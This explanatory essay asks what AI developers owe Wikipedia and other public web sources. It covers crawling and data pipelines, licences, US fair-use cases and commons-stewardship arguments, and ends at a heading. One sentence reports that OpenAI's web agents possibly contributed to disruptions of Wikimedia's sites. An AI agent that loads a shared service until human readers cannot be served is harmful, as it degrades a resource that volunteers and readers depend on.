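# What AI developers owe to the public web text they train on and add to

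## Web text as a shared resource and as training data

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write by processing very large amounts of existing text. Most of that text comes from public web pages, including encyclopedia articles, news, forum posts, shop pages and government notices. Other people wrote those pages, mostly for human readers.

AI developers also add to the text on the web, because people use their models to write web pages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that by August 2026 about 24 percent of the pages open to automatic collection contained text that a language model had written or edited. Developers then train later models on those pages. They may owe credit or payment to the people whose text they use. They may also owe the public some care over generated text (text that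 a language model wrote or substantially rewrote), such as marking it or keeping it out of places where it does damage.

### From an article to a model

A Wikipedia article written by volunteers can reach a language model through Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies part of the web roughly once a month and gives the copies away. Common Crawl says that a large portion of the training text for many language models comes from these archives, and that its October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages.

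A crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, does the copying. According to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its crawler waits a few seconds between requests to the same site, slows down when a server returns errors, and usually takes a random subset of a site's pages rather than the whole site. In a crawl from late 2025, Common Crawl counted 4.3 million pages from all the language editions of Wikipedia combined, or 0.2 percent of the crawl. Only the blog host blogspot.com supplied more. The English edition alone has 7.6 million articles, according to Wikimedia Enterprise, a service for large-scale users run by the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia. So any single month's archive may well miss the bridge, though another month's probably has it.

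Common Crawl stores each page both as raw code and as ready-made plain text. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) lists 84.78 tebibytes of compressed raw pages against 5.84 of plain text. Developers often download the raw pages and extract the text themselves because the ready-made version contains leftover menus and boilerplate, as *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a paper on a Turkish language model, explains. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on preparing such data, finds the core design of data-preparation pipelines "largely homogeneous", so one well-documented case can stand for many of the published ones.

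*Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI built an open model of the same name. The institute started from 104 Common Crawl archives and cut them down in steps.

| Step | Web documents left | Effect on the bridge article |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting text from the raw pages | 252.6 billion | Menus and page code go, the prose stays |
| Filtering by spam, length, repetition and language | 38.8 billion | The English article should pass; a German version drops out |
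| Deleting exact copies | 12.8 billion | Identical captures from different months shrink to one |
| Deleting near-copies | 9.8 billion | One version survives, the most recently crawled |
| Deleting repeated passages | 9.7 billion | Stock passages that also occur elsewhere may go |

To find near-copies, the institute's software first grouped documents with similar fingerprints, then compared the documents in each group by Jaccard similarity. This is the number of elements (typically short word sequences) that two documents share, divided by the number that occur in either. Removing near-copies affects credit because many sites republish Wikipedia articles, and the software chose which copy to keep by crawl date, regardless of who wrote the text first. The copy of the bridge article used in training may therefore come from another site. Duplication on this scale is normal. *CuraWeb* (2026),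 which describes a similar pipeline, reports that removing exact copies reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion.

Footnotes may not make it into the training data. Marin's *Dataset Card*, from another open model project, lists removing reference sections and external links among its cleaning rules, to reduce noise. A developer who wants the references can download them without crawling, because Wikimedia Enterprise's dataset has included them in structured form since May 2026.

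The Olmo team then weighted its web documents, sorting them into 24 topics and, within each topic, 20 tiers of quality. A small classifier scored the quality. It had been trained on examples of good text, which were chatbot-style questions and answers and plain-language explanations from the forum site Reddit. The examples included no encyclopedia text, and it isn't clear how well dry reference prose scores. To set the proportions of the topics, the team trained many very small models on different blends, fitted a regression that predicts test performance from the blend, and chose the blend with the best predicted performance. This shifted the web portion strongly towards science, mathematics and software. The team could also repeat high-quality documents and leave out poor ones.

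Besides the Wikipedia text in the crawl, the team directly added text from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks as they stood in March 2023. This addition made up 2.51 billion of the mix's 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.04 percent. About a third of the available Wikipedia and Wikibooks documents were not added this way.

*The Use of Wikipedia, Wikimedia, and Open Access Content for Artificial Intelligence* (Luth, 2024) repeats a claim from the *Washington Post* that Wikimedia content is almost always the largest source in the datasets behind language models. The volume figures above clearly contradict this for Olmo 3, unless "source" means a single website. The 0.04 percent is a minimum, because the crawled portion also contains Wikipedia pages and copies of them. Volume is also a poor measure of value, since a model may learn more from a thousand words of checked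 fact than from a thousand words of advertising. Luth also acknowledges that nobody outside the companies knows how much Wikimedia material commercial developers use.

This process produces a web corpus, a large collection of text from public web pages that is ready for training. In training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token of a passage, and software adjusts the model's numerical parameters to make the correct token more likely. The bridge article changes those parameters very slightly. The finished model contains no record identifying the article as the source of what the model can later write about the bridge.

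### The same article at the moment of a question

A chatbot can also use the article without having trained on it. In retrieval, a system fetches web pages when a user asks a question and writes the answer from them. If someone asks when the bridge opened, the system searches an index, finds the Wikipedia article, and gives the model its text along with the question. The model then writes a reply, often with a link.

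Companies treat training and search as partly separate uses of web text. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, runs one crawler for training, GPTBot, and another for search, OAI-SearchBot, and lets a site admit either without the other. If a site admits both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes.

The differences between retrieval and training affect what a developer could owe. A retrieval system has the source page available when it answers, so it can easily give credit with a link. Crediting the sources of a sentence that a model produces from its parameters is a much harder technical problem. If an editor corrects the bridge's opening date this morning, a retrieval system can have the correction by the afternoon, while a model trained on last year's text keeps the error until somebody retrains it. A site that blocks a search crawler can drop out of future answers, but Noroozian, Aldana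 and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons*, point out that nobody has an effective way to remove content from a model once its parameters are public.

But retrieval competes more directly with the page, since a reader who gets the date from the chatbot has little reason to open the article. It also sends new requests to the server as users ask more questions, whereas a developer can train on a downloaded archive without ever contacting Wikipedia.

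### What can run out

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is excludable if its provider can keep people from using it, and rival if one person's use leaves less for everyone else. A sandwich is both. Fish in the open sea are rival, but it is hard to keep people from catching them. A subscription database is excludable but not rival, and a lighthouse beam is neither.

The text of the bridge article is non-rival, meaning that ten developers can train on it without leaving any less for the next reader. A password or paywall can keep people out of web text, but Wikipedia's volunteers and hosts have chosen not to use one. If the text were the only thing to protect, it would be hard to see how anyone could take too much of it.

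Wikipedia is a commons, a resource that many people use and maintain under shared rules. Noroozian and colleagues count the volunteers and institutions that write, check and update the material as part of that commons. Much of what these people depend on is rival, meaning that one person's use leaves less for others, and server capacity is the clearest case. In April 2025, as Noroozian and colleagues recount, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that crawlers accounted for 65 percent of its most expensive traffic, and that during spikes it had trouble serving human readers. "Our content is free," the foundation wrote, "but our infrastructure is not." Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the foundation also found that OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on the web by themselves, had possibly contributed to disruptions of its sites.

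Editors' time is also rival, because a volunteer who spends an hour checking a suspicious paragraph can't spend that hour writing. Relying on readers' trust doesn't use it up, but a run of false articles can make readers doubt the accurate ones too.

A commons can be harmed in three ways, which call for different remedies. The first is taking too much of whatever is rival, as a crawler does when it crowds out readers. Slower crawling, bulk downloads or money for servers would help. The second is letting the resource decay. Articles age because fewer people visit, contribute or donate, while everyone goes on using what is there. Economists call this free-riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to maintain it. Slower crawling doesn't help here, because the developer isn't taking anything away. The third is pollution, which means adding material that makes the whole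 less reliable or harder to check. Noroozian and colleagues worry most here about small communities, such as the editors of minority-language Wikipedias, because generated text can look careful while containing wrong facts and bad sourcing, and those editors have little time to check it.

Noroozian and colleagues also compare developers' conduct to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders each add animals to a shared pasture until no grass remains. The comparison fits the servers well but the text badly, because reading text does not use it up. People who think only of the pasture will tend to overlook decay and pollution, where a developer can do harm without taking anything.

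### Licences and robots.txt

The people behind a web page have two existing ways to state what uses they will accept. The first is a legal licence, such as CC BY-SA 4.0, the Creative Commons licence that covers Wikipedia's text. It lets anyone copy and adapt the text, even for profit, if they credit the source and release any adaptation under the same licence, a condition called share-alike. It is unsettled whether share-alike applies to AI training. Luth explains that a statutory exception overrides the licence where one applies, and that EU law has two for the automated analysis of text. One is for research and heritage institutions, and the other is for everyone, unless rights holders reserve their rights. Even where no exception applies, training might not legally count as copying or adapting. Wikipedia editors also keep the rights to their own contributions rather than transferring them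 to the Wikimedia Foundation, so it is unclear who could reserve or enforce those rights for the encyclopedia as a whole.

The other instrument, robots.txt, is technical and much cruder. It is a short text file in which a site owner asks crawlers, by name, to leave certain pages alone. To refuse Common Crawl, the owner writes one line with the crawler's name, CCBot, and a second that reads "Disallow: /". The owner can add another line to request a pause between page fetches. Common Crawl says it obeys, but the file blocks nothing by itself. Specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers* reports that 13 percent of 668,523 websites sampled in September 2026 had such rules for AI crawlers.

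Robots.txt has limits even when crawlers obey it. A new rule stops future visits but doesn't remove copies from older archives, and Olmo 3 used 104 such archives. A site that blocks one company's crawler but allows Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, still ends up in an archive that any company can download. Blocking CCBot too shuts out the researchers who rely on Common Crawl. Noroozian and colleagues object that robots.txt identifies crawlers by name, although most site owners care about purpose, and that some crawlers give false names. They want standards that at least distinguish AI crawlers from search engines and web archives.

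### Reasons for a duty, and three views of it

People who think a developer should credit Wikipedia, or help pay for its servers, may have different reasons. They may think a statute, licence or contract requires it. They may think the developer has a moral obligation, for instance because it profits from unpaid work or burdens people who never agreed to it. Or they may think it is in the developer's own interest, since a developer that needs fresh and accurate text next year has reason to help maintain its sources.

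One of these grounds often applies where another does not. Luth notes that the EU's exceptions for text analysis do not require attribution, so the law may allow a developer to omit credit that it owes in fairness. Self-interest is the least dependable of the three because, unlike a moral duty, it lapses once a developer can get good data some other way or can count on a rival to pay for the upkeep.

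Three views of what developers owe have emerged. The first is that they owe only compliance with copyright law and contracts. The second is that they should give back to the commons they draw on. On this view, developers have a duty of stewardship, which means keeping a shared resource in good condition as well as respecting individual owners' rights. The third is that developers should be responsible for the text their models generate once it is on the web.

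Some of the disagreement is about principle, and evidence will not settle it. Much of it is about facts, such as how much of the web machines now write, whether models trained on that text get worse, and whether generated text damages Wikipedia or its editors catch it. It also matters how often AI systems and web pages cite each other in a circle, so that a claim with one source appears to have several, and whether chatbots draw readers, editors and donations away from the sites they were trained on. A duty to mark generated text makes sense only if the marks survive copying and editing. And if a company can bear a duty only when its competitors accept it too, it is unclear whether any company would go first.

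## The view that copyright and contracts settle what developers owe

On this view, a developer has duties to the owners of the works it copies and to anyone with whom it has signed a contract, but owes nothing further to the web as a whole. Developers and publishers opposing each other in several American court cases both argue from this position. They disagree about what American law requires, which depends mostly on fair use.

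Fair use permits some copying without the owner's consent. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the copier took, and the effect on the market for the work. Purpose and market effect usually matter most. Judges call a use "transformative" if it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original, and this favours the copier. Copyright protects only expression, roughly an author's particular wording, so anyone may use the facts and ideas in a work.

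### The developers' version

Developers hold that learning from a text takes nothing from its author. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), OpenAI asks a New York judge to decide the authors' lawsuits without a trial. It argues that training extracts statistical patterns of language, which nobody owns. It also reports that at most seven in ten million ChatGPT conversation logs reproduced text from the plaintiffs' books, typically a few dozen words. This figure covers what users received, which may be far less than a determined user could extract.

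OpenAI also claims a public benefit. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, it describes fair use as a matter of facts and knowledge belonging to everyone, and says its models have over a billion weekly users.

The US government took OpenAI's side on 1 September 2026, apparently its first intervention in any AI training case, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026). The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) asks the court to judge training separately from whatever the model writes later. Government lawyers argue that training can't replace anyone's article because it shows nothing to the public. In their view, an article's owner can sue over an answer that reproduces the article, but not over one that merely competes with it. They give the example of Joan Didion, who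 typed out Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how the sentences worked and did not owe him money each time she published something of her own.

Matthew Sag, a law professor who agrees with most of this argument, thinks it separates training from outputs too sharply. He imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produces close imitations of them. He thinks it would be artificial to ignore those imitations when judging the training. He would therefore let courts count a developer's handling of outputs for or against the developer when they assess the training.

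The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, cite the novelist Naomi Novik in their *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026), filed in a California case about the Mosaic language models. Novik learned her craft by writing fan fiction, then published fantasy novels that competed with the books she had learned from. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2026), recalls that educational publishers feared the photocopier and film studios feared the video recorder, and that both industries later grew. Such examples are easy to pick after the fact, and they tell us little about a technology that produces the competing works itself.

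Under the developers' version of this view, they may take text freely, and the supply of good text depends on their self-interest. The reasoning is that a firm that needs clean data will filter what it collects or pay for something better. The Justice Department notes that publishers have sold developers access to paywalled and real-time material, and can continue to do so even if training is fair use. OpenAI lists more than 20 publications that became partners in 2024.

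### The publishers' version

Publishers draw the opposite conclusion from the same statute. Three trade bodies make their case in the Association of American Publishers' *Motion for Leave to File an Amici Curiae Brief* (2026), also filed in the Mosaic case. One, which represents scientific and medical publishers, wants AI systems to train on its members' work only with authorisation, compensation and attribution.

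The publishers answer the argument about patterns by saying that copyright covers an author's choice and order of words, which is exactly what a language model learns from. Developers prize well-edited prose because they want their models to write well, and the models then inform and entertain the same readers. The publishers also cite experiments in which researchers extracted long passages of books from commercial models. These results are compatible with OpenAI's figure, because a model can memorise a good deal of text and still rarely reproduce it in ordinary use.

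The publishers also argue that generated books dilute the market even when they contain nothing copied. They cite research by Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel showing that the number of e-books published each month has tripled since ChatGPT's release. They also cite Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues, who found that revenue per book fell most in the genres where generated text had spread furthest. That pattern is consistent with dilution, but the genres that attract mass-produced books may also have lost revenue for other reasons.

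The publishers propose licensing as the remedy. Fees would pay authors and fund new books and reporting, and developers would get human-written text with less machine output mixed in. The publishers list deals with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others, including a 150 million US dollar deal between News Corp and Meta. They also estimate that the market is worth 7.47 billion dollars and will reach 52.4 billion within a decade, but this covers all training data, including images, video and audio, so it is a poor guide to what licensing text could earn.

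The fees might also pay for new writing only indirectly. More than 95 percent of the New York Times works at issue in the newspaper's lawsuit predate OpenAI's founding in 2015, and two-thirds predate 1981, as PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports from the defendants' brief. Paying for articles from the 1970s now cannot encourage anyone to write them, though the owner could choose to spend the money on reporters today.

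### What both sides take for granted

The publishers' and developers' versions of this view both treat a text as property and count only harm to its owner. Neither gives any claim to a reader who comes across a false generated page, or to the volunteer who has to clean it up. Both also rely on markets to keep good text coming. The publishers' version would require developers to get permission to use text, while the developers' version relies on voluntary purchases.

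Each side also presents its own rule as the one that protects small firms, and each asks the judges to leave anything beyond existing law to Congress. The publishers say Congress can act if paying owners proves unworkable, and the government and EFF say it can act if AI calls for new rules. The view therefore allows for new duties, but holds that developers don't have them until a legislature creates them.

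### Rulings and pending cases

American courts have not settled whose version is right. Two federal judges in California ruled for developers in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup found training language models on books "spectacularly" transformative. He doubted that copying from pirate sites could ever be fair use, although EFF reads him as leaving that question undecided. The question matters to OpenAI, which acknowledges training GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on books from Library Genesis, a pirate library.

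Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but much of his opinion helps the publishers. He wrote that developers will generally have to pay for training material, because a model can flood the market with competing works on a scale that no earlier kind of copying allowed. This is probably the best answer to the Didion example, since one young writer with a typewriter cannot produce millions of books. But the plaintiffs had barely argued the point, and the judge did not need it for his decision. The Justice Department calls his reasoning deeply flawed, and other courts are free to adopt or ignore it.

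The developer lost in what Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes as the first appeals ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. ROSS Intelligence had built a search tool for lawyers to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for it, each pairing a legal question with passages from judges' opinions. Many of the questions came from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short editorial summaries of points of law. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that using the headnotes in this way was not fair use. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which ROSS wanted to compete directly and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

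ROSS's tool showed its users only passages from judicial opinions, which have no copyright. So a developer can lose even though its product's answers infringe nothing, which is hard to reconcile with the Justice Department's claim that only answers resembling the original do relevant harm. The Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, draws a similar lesson in Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the judges misapplied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't cover wording when there is almost no other way to express the idea.

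The ruling probably matters less for chatbots than either reaction suggests. ROSS copied from one rival to replace that rival's product. A developer training on billions of pages can say that it copied nearly all of them with no such aim. ROSS's tool also wasn't generative AI, and courts in New York and California don't have to follow the Third Circuit.

The largest dispute is in New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling suits against OpenAI by the Authors Guild and the New York Times together with about a dozen similar cases. In September 2026 the parties asked him to rule on fair use without a trial. The Times says the California rulings don't apply to it because the plaintiffs there failed to show that AI outputs competed with their work, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI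 in US copyright case* (2026) reports that the news publishers also quote Microsoft's lead counsel, who said one advantage of chatbots is that they answer a question instead of returning a list of links.

Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, counts 56 outside briefs that Judge Stein accepted on 6 November, including one from the Wikimedia Foundation that supports neither side. The news publishers alone are suing over 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. The latest reports, from mid-November, show no ruling.

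### Harms without a copyright claim

Suppose the publishers win every one of these cases and a developer pays for all its training text. Its model could still write a fluent new article about the bridge with the wrong opening date, and someone could post it without marking it as generated. Because the wording is new, no copyright owner could complain. Neither copyright nor the developer's licences would help the reader who believes the date or the editor who later finds it in a footnote.

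Whether copyright covers lost readers is a closer question. When the federal appeals court in New York approved Google's book search in 2015, it accepted that a short extract might give someone the fact they needed and so lose the author a sale. It held that copyright does not protect against that loss, because the author never owned the fact. A chatbot that tells a user when a bridge opened is doing much the same thing as the extract. Publishers have a stronger claim when an answer follows an article's structure and phrasing closely enough to replace it, but that claim doesn't cover most of what people look up in an encyclopedia.

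Copyright is least suited to dealing with server load, because the load comes from fetching pages, whoever owns the text. The blog Copyhype recounts a 2025 survey of 66 open-access repositories, which are free online archives of research. More than 90 percent had encountered AI crawlers, and about two-thirds of those had suffered disruptions. Copyhype wants courts to count such disruptions against fair use, but a crawler that requests an out-of-copyright Victorian novel every minute strains the server as much as one that requests a new article.

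A defender can reply that contracts fill this gap, since hosts can sell fast access and block crawlers whose operators refuse to pay. This works for a host that can identify the crawlers and has the staff to negotiate. Many repositories probably have neither advantage.

Licensing also favours owners who hold a lot of text in one place. Sag points out that a market is developing for concentrated collections such as Reddit's, but that no comparable market will emerge for the trillions of tokens a leading model needs. Collective licences, which let one body sell permission for many owners, could extend the market somewhat. The Copyright Clearance Center already sells a collective licence for AI use.

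Wikipedia's volunteers would still get little from a market in permissions, because such a market pays people for text they can withhold. The volunteers have already let everyone copy theirs, on condition that copiers give credit and share any adaptations under the same terms, so a developer has no permission left to buy from them.

### Objections to wider duties

EFF and the Justice Department warn that adding duties to address any harms that copyright misses could entrench the richest companies and close off the open web. EFF opposes a proposed rule under which fair use would protect training only if the developer obtained every copy lawfully. Such a rule would endanger open collections like Common Crawl, which EFF says was used in at least 64 percent of the language models published between 2019 and 2023. Developers would have to trace the owners of pages that someone else collected over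 a decade ago and leave out every work whose owner they could not find. EFF expects that only a very few companies could afford to do this. The Justice Department similarly predicts an oligopoly of large technology firms that would in effect subsidize old media companies.

Publishers argue the opposite, that without licensing only large firms can afford to gather and process huge datasets, while a market could offer small developers prices that vary with use. The deals so far give some support to both views. Most of the best-known buyers are very large companies, but start-ups such as Consensus and Particle have also signed agreements.

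The web could also become less open under the rule developers prefer. Copyhype argues that when archives and encyclopedias bear the costs of commercial crawling, they have less to spend on free access, and the public may end up with fewer open resources.

The warning about rich firms applies to some duties more than others. Getting permission for billions of pages is ruinously expensive because the work grows with the number of owners, and a start-up would have to reach as many owners as Google. A duty to crawl slowly, or to use a bulk download where a site offers one, requires no search for owners and costs a small company very little. A contribution to server costs could rise with the traffic a developer causes, so the heaviest users would pay most of it. EFF and the Justice Department were arguing against compulsory licensing, and their arguments about cost don't apply to duties like these.

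## The view that developers should give back to the commons

Holders of the second view think developers owe more than considerate crawling. A company that builds its product on Wikipedia, open-source code and public archives benefits from work that many people did together, so they think it should help keep that work going. Saffron Huang and Divya Siddarth made an early case for this view in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons* (2023). They argued that models trained on public text may degrade the commons they depend on, and that developers had no process for returning value to the people who produced it. They thought copyright and individual data rights were a poor fit for the problem, since both deal mainly with what one person or company owns.

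### The argument from fair play

The moral case rests on a principle that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955). When people run a joint enterprise under rules that restrict their freedom, Hart wrote, those who have kept the rules have a right to the same restraint from anyone who has benefited from theirs. John Rawls developed the idea in *Legal Obligation and the Duty of Fair Play* (1964). He considered a just and mutually beneficial scheme that works only if nearly everyone cooperates, where cooperating requires some sacrifice and a person could enjoy the benefits without doing their part. Rawls argued that anyone who accepts the benefits of such a scheme has a duty to do their share, even if they never promised to and the scheme would survive without them.

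Wikipedia fits much of this description. Its editors give up free time, follow rules about sourcing and neutrality, and put up with strangers undoing their work. But it has never needed nearly everyone to cooperate. Folha de S.Paulo's *Wikipédia defende meio-termo em disputa judicial entre New York Times e OpenAI* (2026) reports 250,000 volunteers a month for more than 67 million articles. Most readers never edit anything. If accepting the benefit were enough to create a debt, every reader would have one.

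Defenders can distinguish the developer from the schoolchild by pointing out that the volunteers write for readers, who cost little to serve and sometimes become volunteers themselves. In *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop*, Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026) describe how this worked with search engines. Google sent readers to the articles editors had written, and some of those readers began to edit or gave money. Tarkowski works for Open Future, a European think tank, and Valdelli for Wikimedia CH, the Swiss Wikimedia organisation, which commissioned their white paper. They argue that a chatbot breaks this cycle when it answers from an article without sending anyone to it. If they are right, a developer, unlike a schoolchild, uses the volunteers' work while making it harder to recruit their successors.

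Robert Nozick attacked the principle itself in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day, playing records and telling stories. You have sometimes enjoyed listening from your window. Nozick thought you still wouldn't have to give up a day when your turn came, because people can't put others in their debt by handing out benefits that nobody asked for.

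The usual reply is that receiving a benefit is different from accepting one. A. John Simmons, in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), described a man who refuses to help his neighbours with a well and later slips out at night to draw water from it. He sought out the benefit, so he can't complain that others forced it on him. A developer is much more like him than like Nozick's listener. Its engineers write the crawler, choose which pages to keep and pay to process them. The Allen Institute added a separate copy of Wikipedia to Olmo 3's training data, beyond what the web crawl had already supplied. Tarkowski and Valdelli report coordinated scraping of OpenStreetMap, a world map made by volunteers, from 100,000 internet addresses in a single week. Whoever ran those scrapers chose to collect the map data, though some of the scrapers may have had nothing to do with AI.

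So Nozick's objection mostly fails here, but Hart's principle is less clear about what a developer owes. Under it, beneficiaries owe the same kind of restraint that others have shown, and people who reuse Wikipedia's text have to give credit and share adaptations on the same terms, but don't have to pay. Fair play therefore supports credit and sharing quite directly. To argue that developers also owe money, a defender has to treat payment as the company's equivalent of the time volunteers spend editing. That seems reasonable for a firm with large revenues and no volunteers to offer, but an opponent could accept Hart's principle and still reject the equivalence.

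### Text that volunteers gave away

A harder objection is that the volunteers meant to give their text away. They published it under a licence that lets anyone copy it, including companies that hope to make money, so they can hardly demand payment from a company that uses it to build a product.

Tarkowski and Valdelli concede that AI training is the kind of broad reuse that open licences were designed to allow, and that by the original logic of free knowledge it should count as a success. Khattar and Kostakis (2026), in *Mining the commons*, likewise describe mass scraping as legal, though they think it breaks an ethical bargain with contributors.

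One good reply is that Wikipedia's licence requires anyone who reuses the text to credit its contributors and to share adapted versions under the same terms. A developer that cites the licence as proof of the volunteers' generosity should honour the conditions they attached, even where copyright law would excuse it. This gives the volunteers a strong claim to credit, but not to payment.

The licence also covers only the text and gives nobody a right to unlimited use of the servers. Automated visitors account for only about 35 percent of Wikimedia's traffic but most of its expensive traffic, because they make caching harder. Caching means keeping copies of popular pages ready to send. This works well for human readers, who tend to want the same pages at the same time, but crawlers also request obscure pages. The objection therefore does not weaken the claim that developers should cover these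 costs, since volunteers who gave away their text did not commit the foundation to paying for anyone's crawling.

The argument that developers owe something to volunteers because they never foresaw AI is less convincing, though the grievance behind it is real and predates chatbots. In 2014 a dataset for training machine vision drew on 100 million openly licensed photographs from Flickr, and critics later objected to missing credit and to uses they thought unethical. Noroozian and colleagues note that Creative Commons designed its licences to spread work widely, so the licences don't let authors specify which purposes they approve of. Khattar and Kostakis complain that contributors can't allow use for the public good while refusing corporate use. But Wikipedia's licence has always allowed commercial use, and people who began editing after ChatGPT appeared had fair warning. Volunteers' surprise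 is a good reason to offer different terms for future work, but it is harder to see how it creates a debt for work already given.

Many people also feel that AI companies have broken a social contract, under which publishers let search engines copy their pages and got visitors in return. Tarkowski and Valdelli share the feeling, but the history they recount shows how little the two sides had agreed on. Google gave the Wikimedia Foundation more than 10 million US dollars over the years before it became a paying customer. These were gifts, and the foundation had no terms to invoke when Google began showing Wikipedia's content directly in its search results in 2012. The fair-play argument doesn't depend on an agreement, but an arrangement that happened to suit both sides for a decade doesn't oblige anyone to recreate it. The white paper's practical advice is to negotiate the next one.

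Its deeper answer to the apples is what it calls the paradox of open. Advocates of open licences hoped that free copying would weaken concentrated power, but equal permission most benefits whoever has the most computing power. A handful of companies can use the whole of Wikipedia in ways that a school or a small library can't. This explains why the volunteers might feel cheated even though everyone followed the licence. But it is an incomplete argument for a duty, because a company doesn't wrong anyone simply by being better placed to use something that is free to all.

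### What developers could give back

Credit is the easiest request to meet, at least when a chatbot retrieves a page and can link to it. Tarkowski and Valdelli fear that Wikipedia will otherwise become a "dark commons", which supplies AI products without their users noticing. They also want companies to be open about how they use and transform commons material, and to share what users ask, which answers get low ratings or contradict reliable sources, and where coverage is thin. Editors could use these reports to decide which articles to work on first. The reports might cost a developer little money, but it would have to protect users' privacy and would give away some commercially useful information.

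In 2023, Huang and Siddarth similarly asked developers to disclose their training data in a standard form, contribute good data to the commons, and jointly fund organisations that monitor and audit models. They also proposed shared ownership for people who supply data for fine-tuning, the later stage of training that adapts a model using a smaller set of examples. That proposal is easier to carry out than paying for pretraining text, because developers usually know who supplied their fine-tuning examples.

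Khattar and Kostakis call for a commons levy that would treat high-volume AI use as a privileged commercial activity and charge for it according to use, under long-term obligations. They distrust donations as a substitute, citing OpenSSL, a piece of security software that much of the internet relied on. It was receiving roughly 2,000 dollars a year in donations when the Heartbleed bug came to light in 2014, and the emergency money that followed was short-lived.

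They don't settle the rate of the levy or who would collect it. A charge per request would match server costs, but it would miss a developer that trained on Common Crawl's archive and never contacted Wikipedia, even if that developer gained just as much from the articles. A charge on revenue would reach that developer too, but someone would then have to divide the money among all the projects whose text was used. Noroozian and colleagues point out that a commons has no single owner who could accept payment on its behalf. At Wikipedia the rights stay with the editors, some of whom are anonymous or dead. Repaying server costs avoids these problems because the host paid the bill and can be repaid. This is another reason to think that payment for heavy traffic is the best-supported of the demands for money.

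A more ambitious demand is for public AI, which means AI systems that anyone can use on fair terms, that serve public goals, and that answer to a democratic body. Tarkowski and Valdelli list Olmo among the projects that come close to this definition, along with Apertus in Switzerland, SEA-LION in Singapore and Masakhane, which works across Africa. They want Wikimedia to use its reputation to support these projects, help set standards for training on commons data, and eventually work with partners to build a public AI system of its own. They hope that by 2030 Wikimedia's own interfaces will be among the main ways people look things up.

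A commercial developer might ask why fairness requires it to fund a competitor. The white paper mostly avoids this question by assigning the work to the Wikimedia movement and its allies. Its plan guards against the possibility that developers never accept that they owe anything. The paper rejects both closing off the commons and keeping it open while trusting that everyone will benefit.

They also want commons organisations to have a say in the rules, for example at the Agentic AI Foundation, a consortium that maintains the technical standards by which AI agents connect to other services. Its founding members were all large technology companies. Those companies would lose some control if commons organisations had a seat there, and the seat could matter more in the long run than a modest payment, since the standards could determine whether an agent passes on the name of its source.

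### Contributors outside the richest countries

Critics who write about the Global Majority, the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions who make up most of the world's population, see a colonial pattern in this. Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, in *The Costs of Connection* (2019), call it data colonialism. Abeba Birhane, in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), writes about Western companies exporting AI systems to communities that have no control over how the systems are built or governed. Tarkowski and Valdelli draw on these critics to question the free-knowledge movement's basic assumption that removing legal barriers to reuse makes knowledge more equal.

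The strongest example supporters give is the small-language Wikipedias. Many are the only structured source of text in their language, so a developer that wants its model to write that language depends heavily on a few volunteers. Machine traffic can also make up a much larger share of visits there than on the English edition. On a fair-play view, developers may therefore owe the most per article to these communities, which are the least able to ask for anything.

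The comparison with colonialism fits decisions about models better than it fits the use of text. Colonial powers took land and metals, which left the people who lost them with less. A Yoruba article is still there after a company has trained on it, and Yoruba speakers may gain from a model that handles their language well. But if a company in California decides which languages its model supports and what counts as a correct answer, the people who wrote the training text have no say in those decisions.

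A payment to the Wikimedia Foundation in San Francisco wouldn't necessarily help them either. Tarkowski and Valdelli acknowledge that English dominates the Wikimedia movement, that its partnerships favour institutions in rich countries, and that Wikipedia's rule that editors must cite published sources suits places where a lot gets published. A 2010 attempt to allow citations of oral testimony failed. Khattar and Kostakis would therefore earmark revenue from AI companies for under-resourced language editions, community governance and support for contributors. The white paper also recommends that Global Majority groups play a central part in building the technology, for example through a federation of smaller AI projects that run on shared data under public control.

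### The Wikimedia Foundation's brief

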